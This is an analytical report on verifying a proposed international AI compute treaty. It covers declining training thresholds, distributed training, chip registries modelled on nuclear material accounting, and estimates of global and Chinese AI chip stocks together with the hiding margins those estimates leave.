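Algorithmic progress, meaning better model designs, data and training methods, keeps reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. If that computation falls by a factor of k each year, training that needed N chips at the start needs only N / k^t after t years. A verifier that wants to keep detecting clusters capable of this training has to lower its threshold at the same rate.

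The usual value for k is 3, from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that covers language models up to 2023. MIRI's draft treaty still used it in late 2025. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 H100e would have to fall to about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. On the draft's scale of difficulty, the verifier's search would go from fairly easy to one that might not work.

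The threshold depends heavily on the rate. After three years it would be 1,250 H100e with k = 2, but only 80 with k = 5. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that AI systems able to do AI research could push the rate above 3, so an estimate that covers progress only up to 2023 is a weak basis for a treaty meant to last.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. After a similar invention, a threshold could be badly out of date before anyone had time to renegotiate it.

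A secret project benefits only from methods it knows about, and today it could copy much of what others publish. The MIRI draft would therefore ban research that makes frontier training more efficient, as well as limiting the training itself. If the ban worked, k would fall towards 1 and the threshold would last longer; otherwise, the verifier would have to find ever smaller clusters.

### From thousands of chips down to sixteen

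The published thresholds differ by a factor of several hundred. The table shows how much computation a cluster at each threshold could do in 100 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, as the MIRI draft does.

| Proposal | Cluster size | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips (2,000 H100e assumed here) | 1.7 × 10^25 |
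| Scher and Thiergart, one site | 5,000 H100e | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Scher and Thiergart, all 20 sites | 100,000 H100e | 8.5 × 10^26, before any penalty |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 and other models of its generation took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations each. A cluster near the bottom of Baker and colleagues' range could do that much in about four months, and today's methods would produce a better model with the same amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites together could match the largest training runs of 2025, even with an 80% penalty.

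Baker and colleagues chose their threshold so that verifiers could oversee frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller users. The threshold applies to total use, so a large collection of small sites still counts as a violation, and verifiers have to rule out such collections as well as single large sites.

MIRI's draft would require any cluster larger than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit follows from the draft's rules on training, which require approval for runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit runs above 10^24. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues add that few individuals own that many chips. They expect the limit to be hard to enforce, but think it might have to drop to 8.

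Distributed training makes even this limit look less secure. On the curve used above, about a dozen clusters of 16 H100e could together reach 10^24 operations in 100 days. The draft addresses this by counting separate clusters as one if they have fast links (more than 25 gigabits per second) or work together on the same task. Google's run across four regions used at most 5 gigabits per second, so it would not have met the speed test. The shared-task test would cover such a run, but only if the verifier learned that the clusters were working together.

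The draft also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. This helps because every site in Covenant-72B and similar runs had to hold the whole model. As Macrocosmos points out, this means the site with the least memory limits the model's size. Each site in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200s, which exceed the draft's limits on both memory and computing power.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training, but such a limit would not stop methods that divide the model itself among sites. Pluralis, a company that develops these methods, reports training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. That model is small, though, and a state would find it hard to keep a frontier-scale version of such a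 network secret.

*The Closing Window* suggests permitting only smaller unmonitored clusters if a memory limit failed, which would require more intrusive tracking. Internet providers could also look for traffic between sites, although a competent state might disguise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. The experiments so far make this plausible for groups of medium-sized sites, but they are much weaker evidence that a state could train a frontier model on thousands of tiny ones.

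### Whether a small cluster is too far behind to matter

A violator with few chips may pose little danger if everyone else has far more. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, so those with the most computing power should keep the most capable systems. A site with 5,000 H100e has about 0.3% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If a treaty covers only the most capable AI at any given time, verifiers could concentrate on large clusters and raise the threshold as the frontier advances.

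This argument works well for an agreement that lets development continue under common rules, such as safety tests before release. The violator would gain an untested model, but that model would probably be weaker than its rivals' tested ones, and the violator would have few chips to run it on.

The counterargument does not work for an agreement that stops development. Under MIRI's draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and one hidden site with 5,000 H100e could pass that limit in less than three days. The violator would then be ahead of every state that obeyed, at least among newly trained models. The counterargument also fails if some capability is dangerous in itself. A model that could help design a biological weapon would still be dangerous if other countries had better models.

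The smallest cluster that matters therefore depends on the treaty's purpose as well as on technology. For a treaty that regulates AI but lets it keep advancing, a threshold of tens of thousands of H100e could be enough, provided verifiers add up the computing power of sites that might be cooperating. A freeze on AI capabilities needs a threshold so low that verifiers might miss some violations, according to estimates by the people who proposed the freeze.

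## Counting chips from the factory onward

Verifiers can look for missing chips instead of hidden data centers. Most published verification designs would start counting chips at the factory, before they are shipped to different places.

### The entries in the account

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a chain of custody that begins with the wafer. An international consortium would track each wafer from the fabrication plant to the firms that cut and package it. Shavit stresses secure transport at this stage because cutting and packaging plants are less concentrated than fabrication plants. If wafers or dies went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, the consortium would record the chip's unique number and owner in a directory, and would update the entry if someone resold or damaged the chip.

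In practice, inspectors would compare five counts:

1. wafers that enter the fabrication plant
2. dies that pass testing, and dies that fail
3. stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that arrive at the packaging plant
4. finished packages that leave it
5. serial numbers that the maker enters in the registry

Each count sets a maximum for the later ones. A plant can't package more chips than it has good dies for, and every finished package should have a serial number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but leaves open how to do this cheaply without harming the chip.

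The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to keep track of AI chips after they are sold and update their registers at least every 90 days. States would announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips.

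*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes separate records of the materials and machines that go into chip plants, what the plants make and sell, and who holds each chip afterwards, so a chip that disappears from the owners' records should still appear in the factory's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with a registry among allied countries and adding chain-of-custody rules later.

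With these records, inspectors can calculate a material balance for each country:

*unaccounted stock = initial inventory + production + imports − exports − scrap − verified closing stock*

For example, if a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 300,000, imports 200,000, exports 250,000 and scraps 50,000, it should have 1,200,000 at the end. If inspectors can verify only 1,185,000, then 15,000 are missing. Inspectors can also check the country's import and export figures against its trading partners' records.

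### How nuclear inspectors treat a shortfall

Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted For* gives it as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the opening stock, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the closing stock. If a plant handles separate items, the result should be zero, and any other number is a sign of a problem. If it handles bulk material, such as powder or liquid, inspectors expect a nonzero result because no measurement is exact.

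Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a shortfall matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

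According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group spent several years settling the meaning of four terms that the IAEA's model agreement had not defined: significant quantities, timely detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

An AI treaty would need numbers for the same four terms. The significant quantity would be especially hard to agree on, because it depends on the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100e, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips. The quantity would also keep falling as algorithms improved, whereas the one for plutonium stays at 8 kg.

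Timing is also a problem because chips can be used without conversion in a building with power, cooling and a network. A hidden site with 5,000 H100e could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within three days, so a register updated every 90 days might reveal missing chips only after someone had used them. Quarterly updates could be enough for an agreement that covers training runs lasting several months.

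### An illustrative count of 10 million chips

Suppose a country should have 10 million AI chips, and the balance has a standard error of 2%, or 200,000 chips. (The standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the result.) Inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a diversion. If the errors follow a bell curve, the calculation goes like this:

1. When nothing is missing, chance alone produces an apparent shortfall above 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time. Inspectors therefore set the alarm at 1.645 × 200,000, or 329,000 chips.
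2. To have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above that level.
3. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 × 200,000, or about 658,000 chips.

If the loss were smaller, at 329,000 chips, inspectors would notice it half the time. A state that took 300,000 would have a better than even chance of escaping notice, and that many H100s would have about a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

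Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) recounts a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to extract plutonium from spent fuel. With a 1% measurement error and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA later seems to have dropped this measure of its accuracy, which Lyman suspects may have helped to conceal poor results.

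Lyman would accept more false alarms for a better chance of catching a diversion. In the chip example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would lower the detectable loss only to about 497,000 chips. A more accurate count would help much more. The table shows how accurate the count of 10 million chips would have to be to detect smaller losses at the original 5% rates.

| Loss to detect | Largest acceptable standard error | Share of 10 million chips |
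|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 30,400 chips | 0.3% |
| 5,000 chips | 1,520 chips | 0.015% |
| 16 chips | 5 chips | 0.00005% |

### What serial numbers add

A statistical estimate of a country's chips is unlikely to be accurate to 0.015%, but a count of individual chips might be. Finished chips are separate items, so the difference between the number recorded and the number found should be zero, apart from mistakes and genuine losses.

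Suppose each of the 10 million records has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong for an innocent reason, such as a misread label or an unreported breakage. Inspectors would expect about 10,000 unexplained chips, with a standard error of 100. They could reliably detect about 330 further missing chips instead of 658,000.

This assumes that inspectors know the innocent error rate. If it could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, innocent errors could account for 5,000 to 15,000 chips, and a diversion of several thousand could pass for carelessness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this the "missing chips problem". As long as some chips really do get lost, a state could send others to a secret data center and claim to have lost them too. The paper suggests denying missing chips the renewable licenses that future hardware might need to run.

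Serial numbers also help inspectors follow up a shortfall. An estimate might suggest that 10,000 chips are missing somewhere in a country, but a registry would show which chips they are and who last owned them. Shavit proposes that the consortium investigate any owner who reports losing a large number.

The count is less secure while chips are moving. An operator could say that the chips an inspector wants to see have just left the building. Baker suggests that data centers and warehouses should have to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. Avellar and Grunewald find that remote checks on a chip's location offer little visibility during shipping and storage, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on records, cameras and visits between the factory and the data center.

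### Yield and scrap

A die has no entry in the registry until it becomes a finished chip, and a chip loses its entry when it is scrapped, so yield and scrap figures are the weakest parts of the account. The IAEA's list of ways to falsify nuclear records includes understating what enters the stock and overstating what leaves it. A chip maker could do the first by reporting good dies as defective, or the second by reporting working chips as scrap.

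Even a small, steady error in the yield can hide many chips. If a plant makes 100,000 good chips a month and inspectors know the output with a standard error of 1%, they could reliably detect a monthly loss of at least 3,290 chips. A loss of 1,000 chips a month would be too small to detect reliably in any one month, but would total 12,000 after a year. The IAEA calls slow removal like this "protracted diversion".

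Whether the inspectors notice that 12,000 chips are missing depends on whether their errors are independent from month to month. If they are, the errors partly cancel out, and the smallest detectable loss over a year is about 11,400 chips, so the inspectors would probably notice. But if they misjudge the yield in the same direction every month, the errors add up and the smallest detectable loss rises to about 39,500.

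Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by tracking defective dies as well as finished chips. The number of dies printed on a wafer is fixed, so the dies in finished chips and the stored rejects should add up to the total printed. Inspectors could count the rejects and test a random sample to check that they are defective. The plant would have to let outsiders handle its products and learn its yield, which chip makers usually keep secret.

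Checks at the factory gate would be a weak substitute. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left a former missile plant. But a van can carry thousands of chips, and a chip plant sends out legitimate shipments all the time.

Disputes over unaccounted-for material at nuclear plants can last for years. At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994, 69 kg was unaccounted for. The plant's instruments could measure the residue only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the operator at first refused to cut open the equipment. It agreed after an advocacy group made the shortfall public, then spent two years and $100 million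 reducing the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

Accounting can also reveal problems that other systems miss. In 2005, while several safety indicators at Britain's Thorp plant were malfunctioning, the plant's accounts gave the first warning of a leak that contained about 190 kg of plutonium, but only eight months after the leak began.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they don't stick to pipes or dissolve. Inspectors can account for scrapped chips if they see each one destroyed. Scher and colleagues would require a certificate for every destruction and ban the unauthorized resale of parts. Baker suggests that owners could instead store retired chips until they are obsolete, so that inspectors can keep counting them. The treaty should probably also set a deadline for explaining a shortfall, given the Tokaimura dispute.

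### Checks from memory, packaging and lithography

Inspectors can check a factory's figures against the supplies it received. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fabrication of processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

HBM gives the most direct check on how many chips a plant has made. The maximum is the number of HBM stacks the plant receives divided by the number each chip needs. A plant that receives 850,000 stacks for a chip that needs eight can make at most 106,250 chips. If it reports 100,000, it could have hidden at most 6,250, and fewer if assembly ruined some of the stacks. This limit is reliable only if the plant had no older stock of HBM.

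Lithography machines give a much looser limit. A machine that can expose 150 wafers an hour and runs for 7,000 hours a year can process 52,500 wafers a year if each needs 20 exposures. At 60 dies per wafer, that is 3.15 million dies before rejects. Most of them might be legitimate smartphone chips, which Scher and colleagues note are made with some of the same processes.

| Input | What it limits | Why the limit is loose |
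|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Finished chips of any model that uses it | Spare, ruined or stockpiled stacks; some chips use other memory |
| Advanced packaging | Finished packages in a given period | Shows capacity rather than output; other products may use the same lines |
| EUV lithography machines | Wafers with the finest circuits, including at secret plants | The same machines make other chips; older machines can make less advanced AI chips |

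Lithography records are more useful for ruling out secret plants. If a country's EUV machines are all in known plants, none can be in a hidden one. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it would be difficult to build a plant that could make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Both points hold only where inspectors can see the inputs to chipmaking, and China is developing its own supply chain.

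These checks are valuable mainly because they are independent. Memory and processors usually come from different companies, often in different countries, so anyone giving a false account would need help from both. The checks are not very precise, however. If inspectors estimate a year's output of one million chips once from dies and once from memory, each with a 1% standard error, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 14,100 chips. Inspectors could then reliably detect only discrepancies of more than about 46,500 chips, and would still need serial numbers to find smaller ones.

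### Chips sold before anyone kept count

Factory monitoring comes too late for chips that companies have already sold. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. These chips limit how small a training run the system could detect.

A material balance does not reveal chips that a state never declared. If a state leaves 50,000 chips out of its initial inventory and never shows them to inspectors, the chips are missing from both the opening and the closing stock, so the balance still comes to zero. Inspectors could discover the omission only by comparing the declaration with an independent estimate of the country's chips. If that estimate were 10 million with a 2% standard error, several hundred thousand hidden chips could still go undetected.

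Sales records are the most obvious source for an independent estimate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census of existing chips based on chip makers' records and any government registries. According to the paper, high coverage should be relatively easy because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and export controls already require records. The paper suggests that the remaining gap could become about as small as other minor sources of computing power, such as gaming cards.

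That seems optimistic for a treaty with a low threshold. A census covering 95% of 10 million chips would still miss 500,000. This might not matter much if they were scattered among thousands of small owners, but it would if one government had most of them. The paper says that perfect coverage would be "practically quite difficult" and that governments could push companies to falsify their records.

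A declaration period could bring in many of the chips that sales records miss. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to find their clusters, report them and move them into monitored facilities. This could work like an amnesty for private owners, who held the chips legally before the treaty and could keep them and use them remotely after the move. A company or university would therefore have little reason to hide its chips. A state that wanted a secret project would still have a reason to hide chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could undermine its own search for them.

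The draft also discusses shorter deadlines for larger sites. Owners of more than 100,000 H100e might have 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 another 30. Staggering the deadlines would deal with the most powerful clusters first and give intelligence agencies time to prepare for the smaller ones, but Scher and colleagues warn that it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

Governments could make older chips that have already been located easier to monitor by fitting them with new security devices. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one such device would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install on existing chips. Installation requires physical access, so this would not help with chips that nobody has found.

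### Waiting for old chips to wear out

The remaining old chips will eventually fail or become obsolete, but it is unclear how soon. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last "only a few years" but give no data. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, so even the oldest have been in use for only about four years, and nobody knows yet how many will last ten.

The share of hidden chips still working after five years would be 77% if 5% failed each year, 59% if 10% failed, and 33% if 20% failed. A state could keep some chips in storage as spares.

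Commercial owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space. Their replacement schedules are a poor guide to how long a secret project would keep its chips, since a state that could not easily get new chips would have good reason to keep using old ones.

Old chips lose importance if everyone else keeps buying better ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips would take more than a year to replace existing ones as a large part of the world's computing power. Under a treaty that lets AI development continue, a hidden stock from before the agreement would make up a shrinking share of the total.

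Under a freeze, that share would fall much more slowly. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans research into better AI chips and allows limits on how many new chips factories make. Old chips would then stay close to the best available, and only wear would reduce the hidden stock.

Algorithmic progress could more than make up for chip failures. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and 10% of them fail each year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After three years, 72,900 chips would still work, and they could train a model that would have needed almost 2 million chips at the start. A freeze would therefore become safer over time only if the ban on research into better algorithms also worked.

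## Estimates of how many AI chips exist

Inspectors would need an independent estimate of a state's chip stock to check its initial declaration. Several groups have already estimated how many AI chips exist worldwide and in China, without access to companies' sales records. The margins of error in these estimates give a first idea of how many chips a state could leave out of its declaration without contradicting anything outsiders know.

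### From company revenue to chips

The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that works backwards from money because chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI takes four steps:

1. Start with the revenue Nvidia reports from AI computing hardware each quarter.
2. Divide that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
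3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get a number of chips.
4. Multiply by the model's speed relative to an H100, in 8-bit arithmetic, to get H100e.

Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation of chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $37,000 each, that is about 297,000 chips. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the quarter's sales come to about 750,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The price is the main uncertainty. Epoch AI thinks it could be from $33,000 to $42,000, which gives a range of 660,000 to 840,000 H100e.

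The other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on them from Broadcom's earnings, and their price from component costs and profit margins. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies on a company statement about one chip model and on the size of Amazon's data centers. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures rather than using a revenue model.

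Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the method when he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. That is close for an outside estimate, but the 460,000 Blackwells missing from it have the computing power of about 1.16 million H100s, or almost four-fifths that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other company.

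### The world total

The table adds up the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which run to late 2025. The low end of each range is the sum of the low ends of the 90% intervals, and the high end is the sum of the high ends. The ranges are therefore too wide if errors in different quarters partly cancel out.

| Designer | Median total (million H100e) | Range (million H100e) |
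|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 9.6–13.4 |
| Google | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 |
| Amazon | 1.9 | None published |
| AMD | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 |

The medians add up to about 18 million H100e. The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others. It omits gaming cards and most smaller chip makers, and it doesn't subtract chips that have failed. Epoch AI warns that its ranges for the number of Huawei chips have little statistical basis, so the narrow range in the last row is misleading.

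Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centers. Inspectors would therefore find many chips idle for innocent reasons, so an idle chip would not be a sign of cheating.

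The total is growing fast. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold per quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI put growth at roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost two-thirds of Google's total in the table.

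Epoch AI's *AI chips* also puts growth in the total stock at 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the stock would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year, and a 5% error in estimating it would amount to 2.5 million H100e.

### Where the chips went

Revenue figures show who sold the chips but often not where they ended up. To estimate national shares, Epoch AI uses customs records, which work well because plants in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. It then adds the chips that countries make for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives the US share for the first half of 2026 as 78%.

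The same report puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips rather than computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty would have to handle both units, because inspectors count chips but most proposed thresholds refer to computing power.

Another approach is to count known clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that 75% of the computing power in the clusters it counted was in the United States and 15% was in China. This method is little help in finding undeclared chips because it includes only clusters that someone has noticed. In a note on global computing capacity, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such data on China as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

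### China's chips, counted by source

In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power by different methods. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China could have obtained by every route, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
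| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The figures for Chinese chips come largely from company reports and Epoch AI's data, but those chips' performance is uncertain. The smuggling figure comes from a simulation with many assumed inputs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later gave a higher median estimate of 660,000.

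Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. Zakaria started with known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the result to account for unreported ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that rented capacity will rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A treaty should count the rented chips separately from those inside China, because they are in Malaysia and other countries, whose governments would have to declare them. Without them, the median estimate for chips inside China is about 1.8 million H100e, with a range of roughly 1.15 to 3.0 million.

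The low and high ends of Zakaria's total range are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. That range would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely because a mistake about legal imports has little to do with one about rented chips. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million chips in total and 1.4 to 2.7 million inside China.

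### China's chips, inferred from their use

Nick Corvino approached the question from the other side in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services need. The calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e.
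3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, this requires another 128,000 H100e.
4. The sum, about 558,000 H100e, is the minimum that China must have. Corvino assumes that this is only 20% of the whole stock, which gives 2.8 million.

The two medians are nearly the same, although Zakaria and Corvino did not compare results until both had finished. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step multiplies the result by five by dividing it by 20%, an assumption based on conversations and common estimates. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e. Lowering the assumption from 20% to 19% adds almost 150,000 H100e, more than the entire estimate for training.

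The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but applies it to a figure that already includes idle chips. The number working at an average moment would be about 271,000 H100e (237,000 for services and 34,000 for training). Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published result. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of two, though their ranges would still overlap.

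A secret cluster's chips would appear in Zakaria's count if they came through a route that the count covers, but not in Corvino's minimum, which includes only work that outsiders know about or can guess at. Corvino allows 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military and industrial systems combined, and is less confident in this figure than in any other. More than 2 million H100e, the difference between the estimated total of 2.8 million and the minimum of 558,000, have no identified use. Most of them are probably waiting for installation, idle between training runs or in reserve, but an estimate of demand cannot rule out that some are in a secret project.

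### China's official total

Zhang Yunming, China's vice minister of industry and information technology, said in April 2026 that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to the Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second.

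The figure attracted attention because it was far higher than those in Top500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a *South China Morning Post* article, notes that the fastest Chinese machine on the list had less than 0.1 exaflops and the fastest American one about 1.8. The ratio of 6,000 in the title implies a baseline of about 0.3 exaflops, presumably the combined total of the Chinese machines.

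Part of the difference comes from the number format. Top500 ranks machines by how fast they calculate with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need for accuracy. AI needs less precision, and China's total is for 16-bit calculations, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second but at most 67 trillion 64-bit ones, a ratio of about 15 to 1. For some newer AI chips, the ratio is much higher.

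If the ratio is 15, a factor of about 400 remains, probably mostly because the two sources count different things. Top500 lists individual machines whose owners submit test results, and Chinese owners have stopped submitting results for their most advanced machines. The official total covers the whole country, including commercial data centers that would never apply for a place on the list. The "dark" computing power in the headline is therefore mostly ordinary capacity that Top500 was never meant to measure.

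The Chinese government's figure of 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100e, at 989 trillion calculations per second for each H100. That is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China and Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million (10% of 20 million). Zakaria and Epoch AI share much of their data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, but the Chinese government presumably counted independently.

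The official figure warrants some caution because it isn't clear which chips qualify as "intelligent computing" or whether the total includes smuggled ones. The figure has also risen suspiciously fast. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that the head of China's National Data Administration gave it as 780 exaflops in August 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the agency's figure for the end of that year was 1,590 exaflops.

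The increase equals about 820,000 H100e in roughly four months. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei's chips and Nvidia's legal exports to China added only about 270,000 H100e in the second half of 2025. Smuggled chips and other Chinese chips would explain some of the gap, but a wider definition or late reporting probably accounts for part of it.

CGTN also describes a national platform for monitoring and distributing computing power, which had connected about 1,370 of the 1,882 exaflops, leaving about 500,000 H100e unconnected. A government that wanted to declare its chips honestly might therefore have to search for some of them.

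### From estimation error to a hiding margin

Suppose outsiders estimate that a state has between L and U chips, and the state declares D. Their estimate justifies an objection only if D is less than L. A state that has T chips can therefore leave out up to T − L of them without contradicting the estimate. In the worst case, T equals U, and the state can leave out U − L chips, the full width of the interval.

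The range for Zakaria's total is 3.0 million H100e wide, and the range for chips inside China is about 1.87 million H100e wide. If the true number inside China is the median of 1.8 million, the margin is about 670,000. The table shows how many clusters of various sizes would fit into each of these margins.

| Cluster | Full interval (3.0 million) | Inside China, worst case (1.87 million) | Inside China, at the median (670,000) |
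|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 188,000 | 117,000 | 42,000 |
| 5,000 H100e, one of Scher and Thiergart's sites | 600 | 370 | 130 |
| 100,000 H100e, all 20 of their sites | 30 | 19 | 7 |
| 1,475,000 H100e, Colossus 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Even if the errors are independent, which gives the narrower range, the margin at the median is about 430,000 H100e, enough for four clusters of 100,000. An outside estimate this accurate could expose a declaration that left out most of a country's chips, but not one that left out only enough for a training run as large as the biggest of 2025.

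These margins reflect what outsiders don't know, and a state could hide much less than that from inspectors. Some of the uncertainty is about how fast the chips are rather than how many there are. For example, the range for Chinese-made chips is wide largely because it is unclear how many H100e each Huawei chip is worth. Inspectors could resolve this by counting and testing the chips, so it would not help a state hide any.

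A secret project also couldn't use every chip that outsiders have failed to count. Many of them belong to companies that need them, and nobody can train a secret model on a chip while it is serving customers. The government may not know who has the smuggled chips, and would have to collect them without anyone revealing the effort.

Sales and production records would narrow the margin further. If Nvidia and AMD gave inspectors the serial number of every chip they legally sold to China, the uncertainty of 175,000 H100e about legal imports would almost disappear. If Chinese chip makers opened their production records, the uncertainty about domestic chips would shrink by most of its 540,000 H100e. The 1.15 million H100e range for smuggled chips would remain, because no seller has a record of delivering them to China.

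Inspectors could still put an upper limit on the number of chips smuggled into China by elimination. Any Nvidia chip they find in another country can't be in China. At the end of 2025, the world outside China had about 18 million H100e. If inspectors could account for 99% of that, at most 180,000 H100e could have ended up in China, compared with an upper estimate of more than 1.3 million today. Nearly every other country with a large stock, including the United States, would also have to open its data centers.

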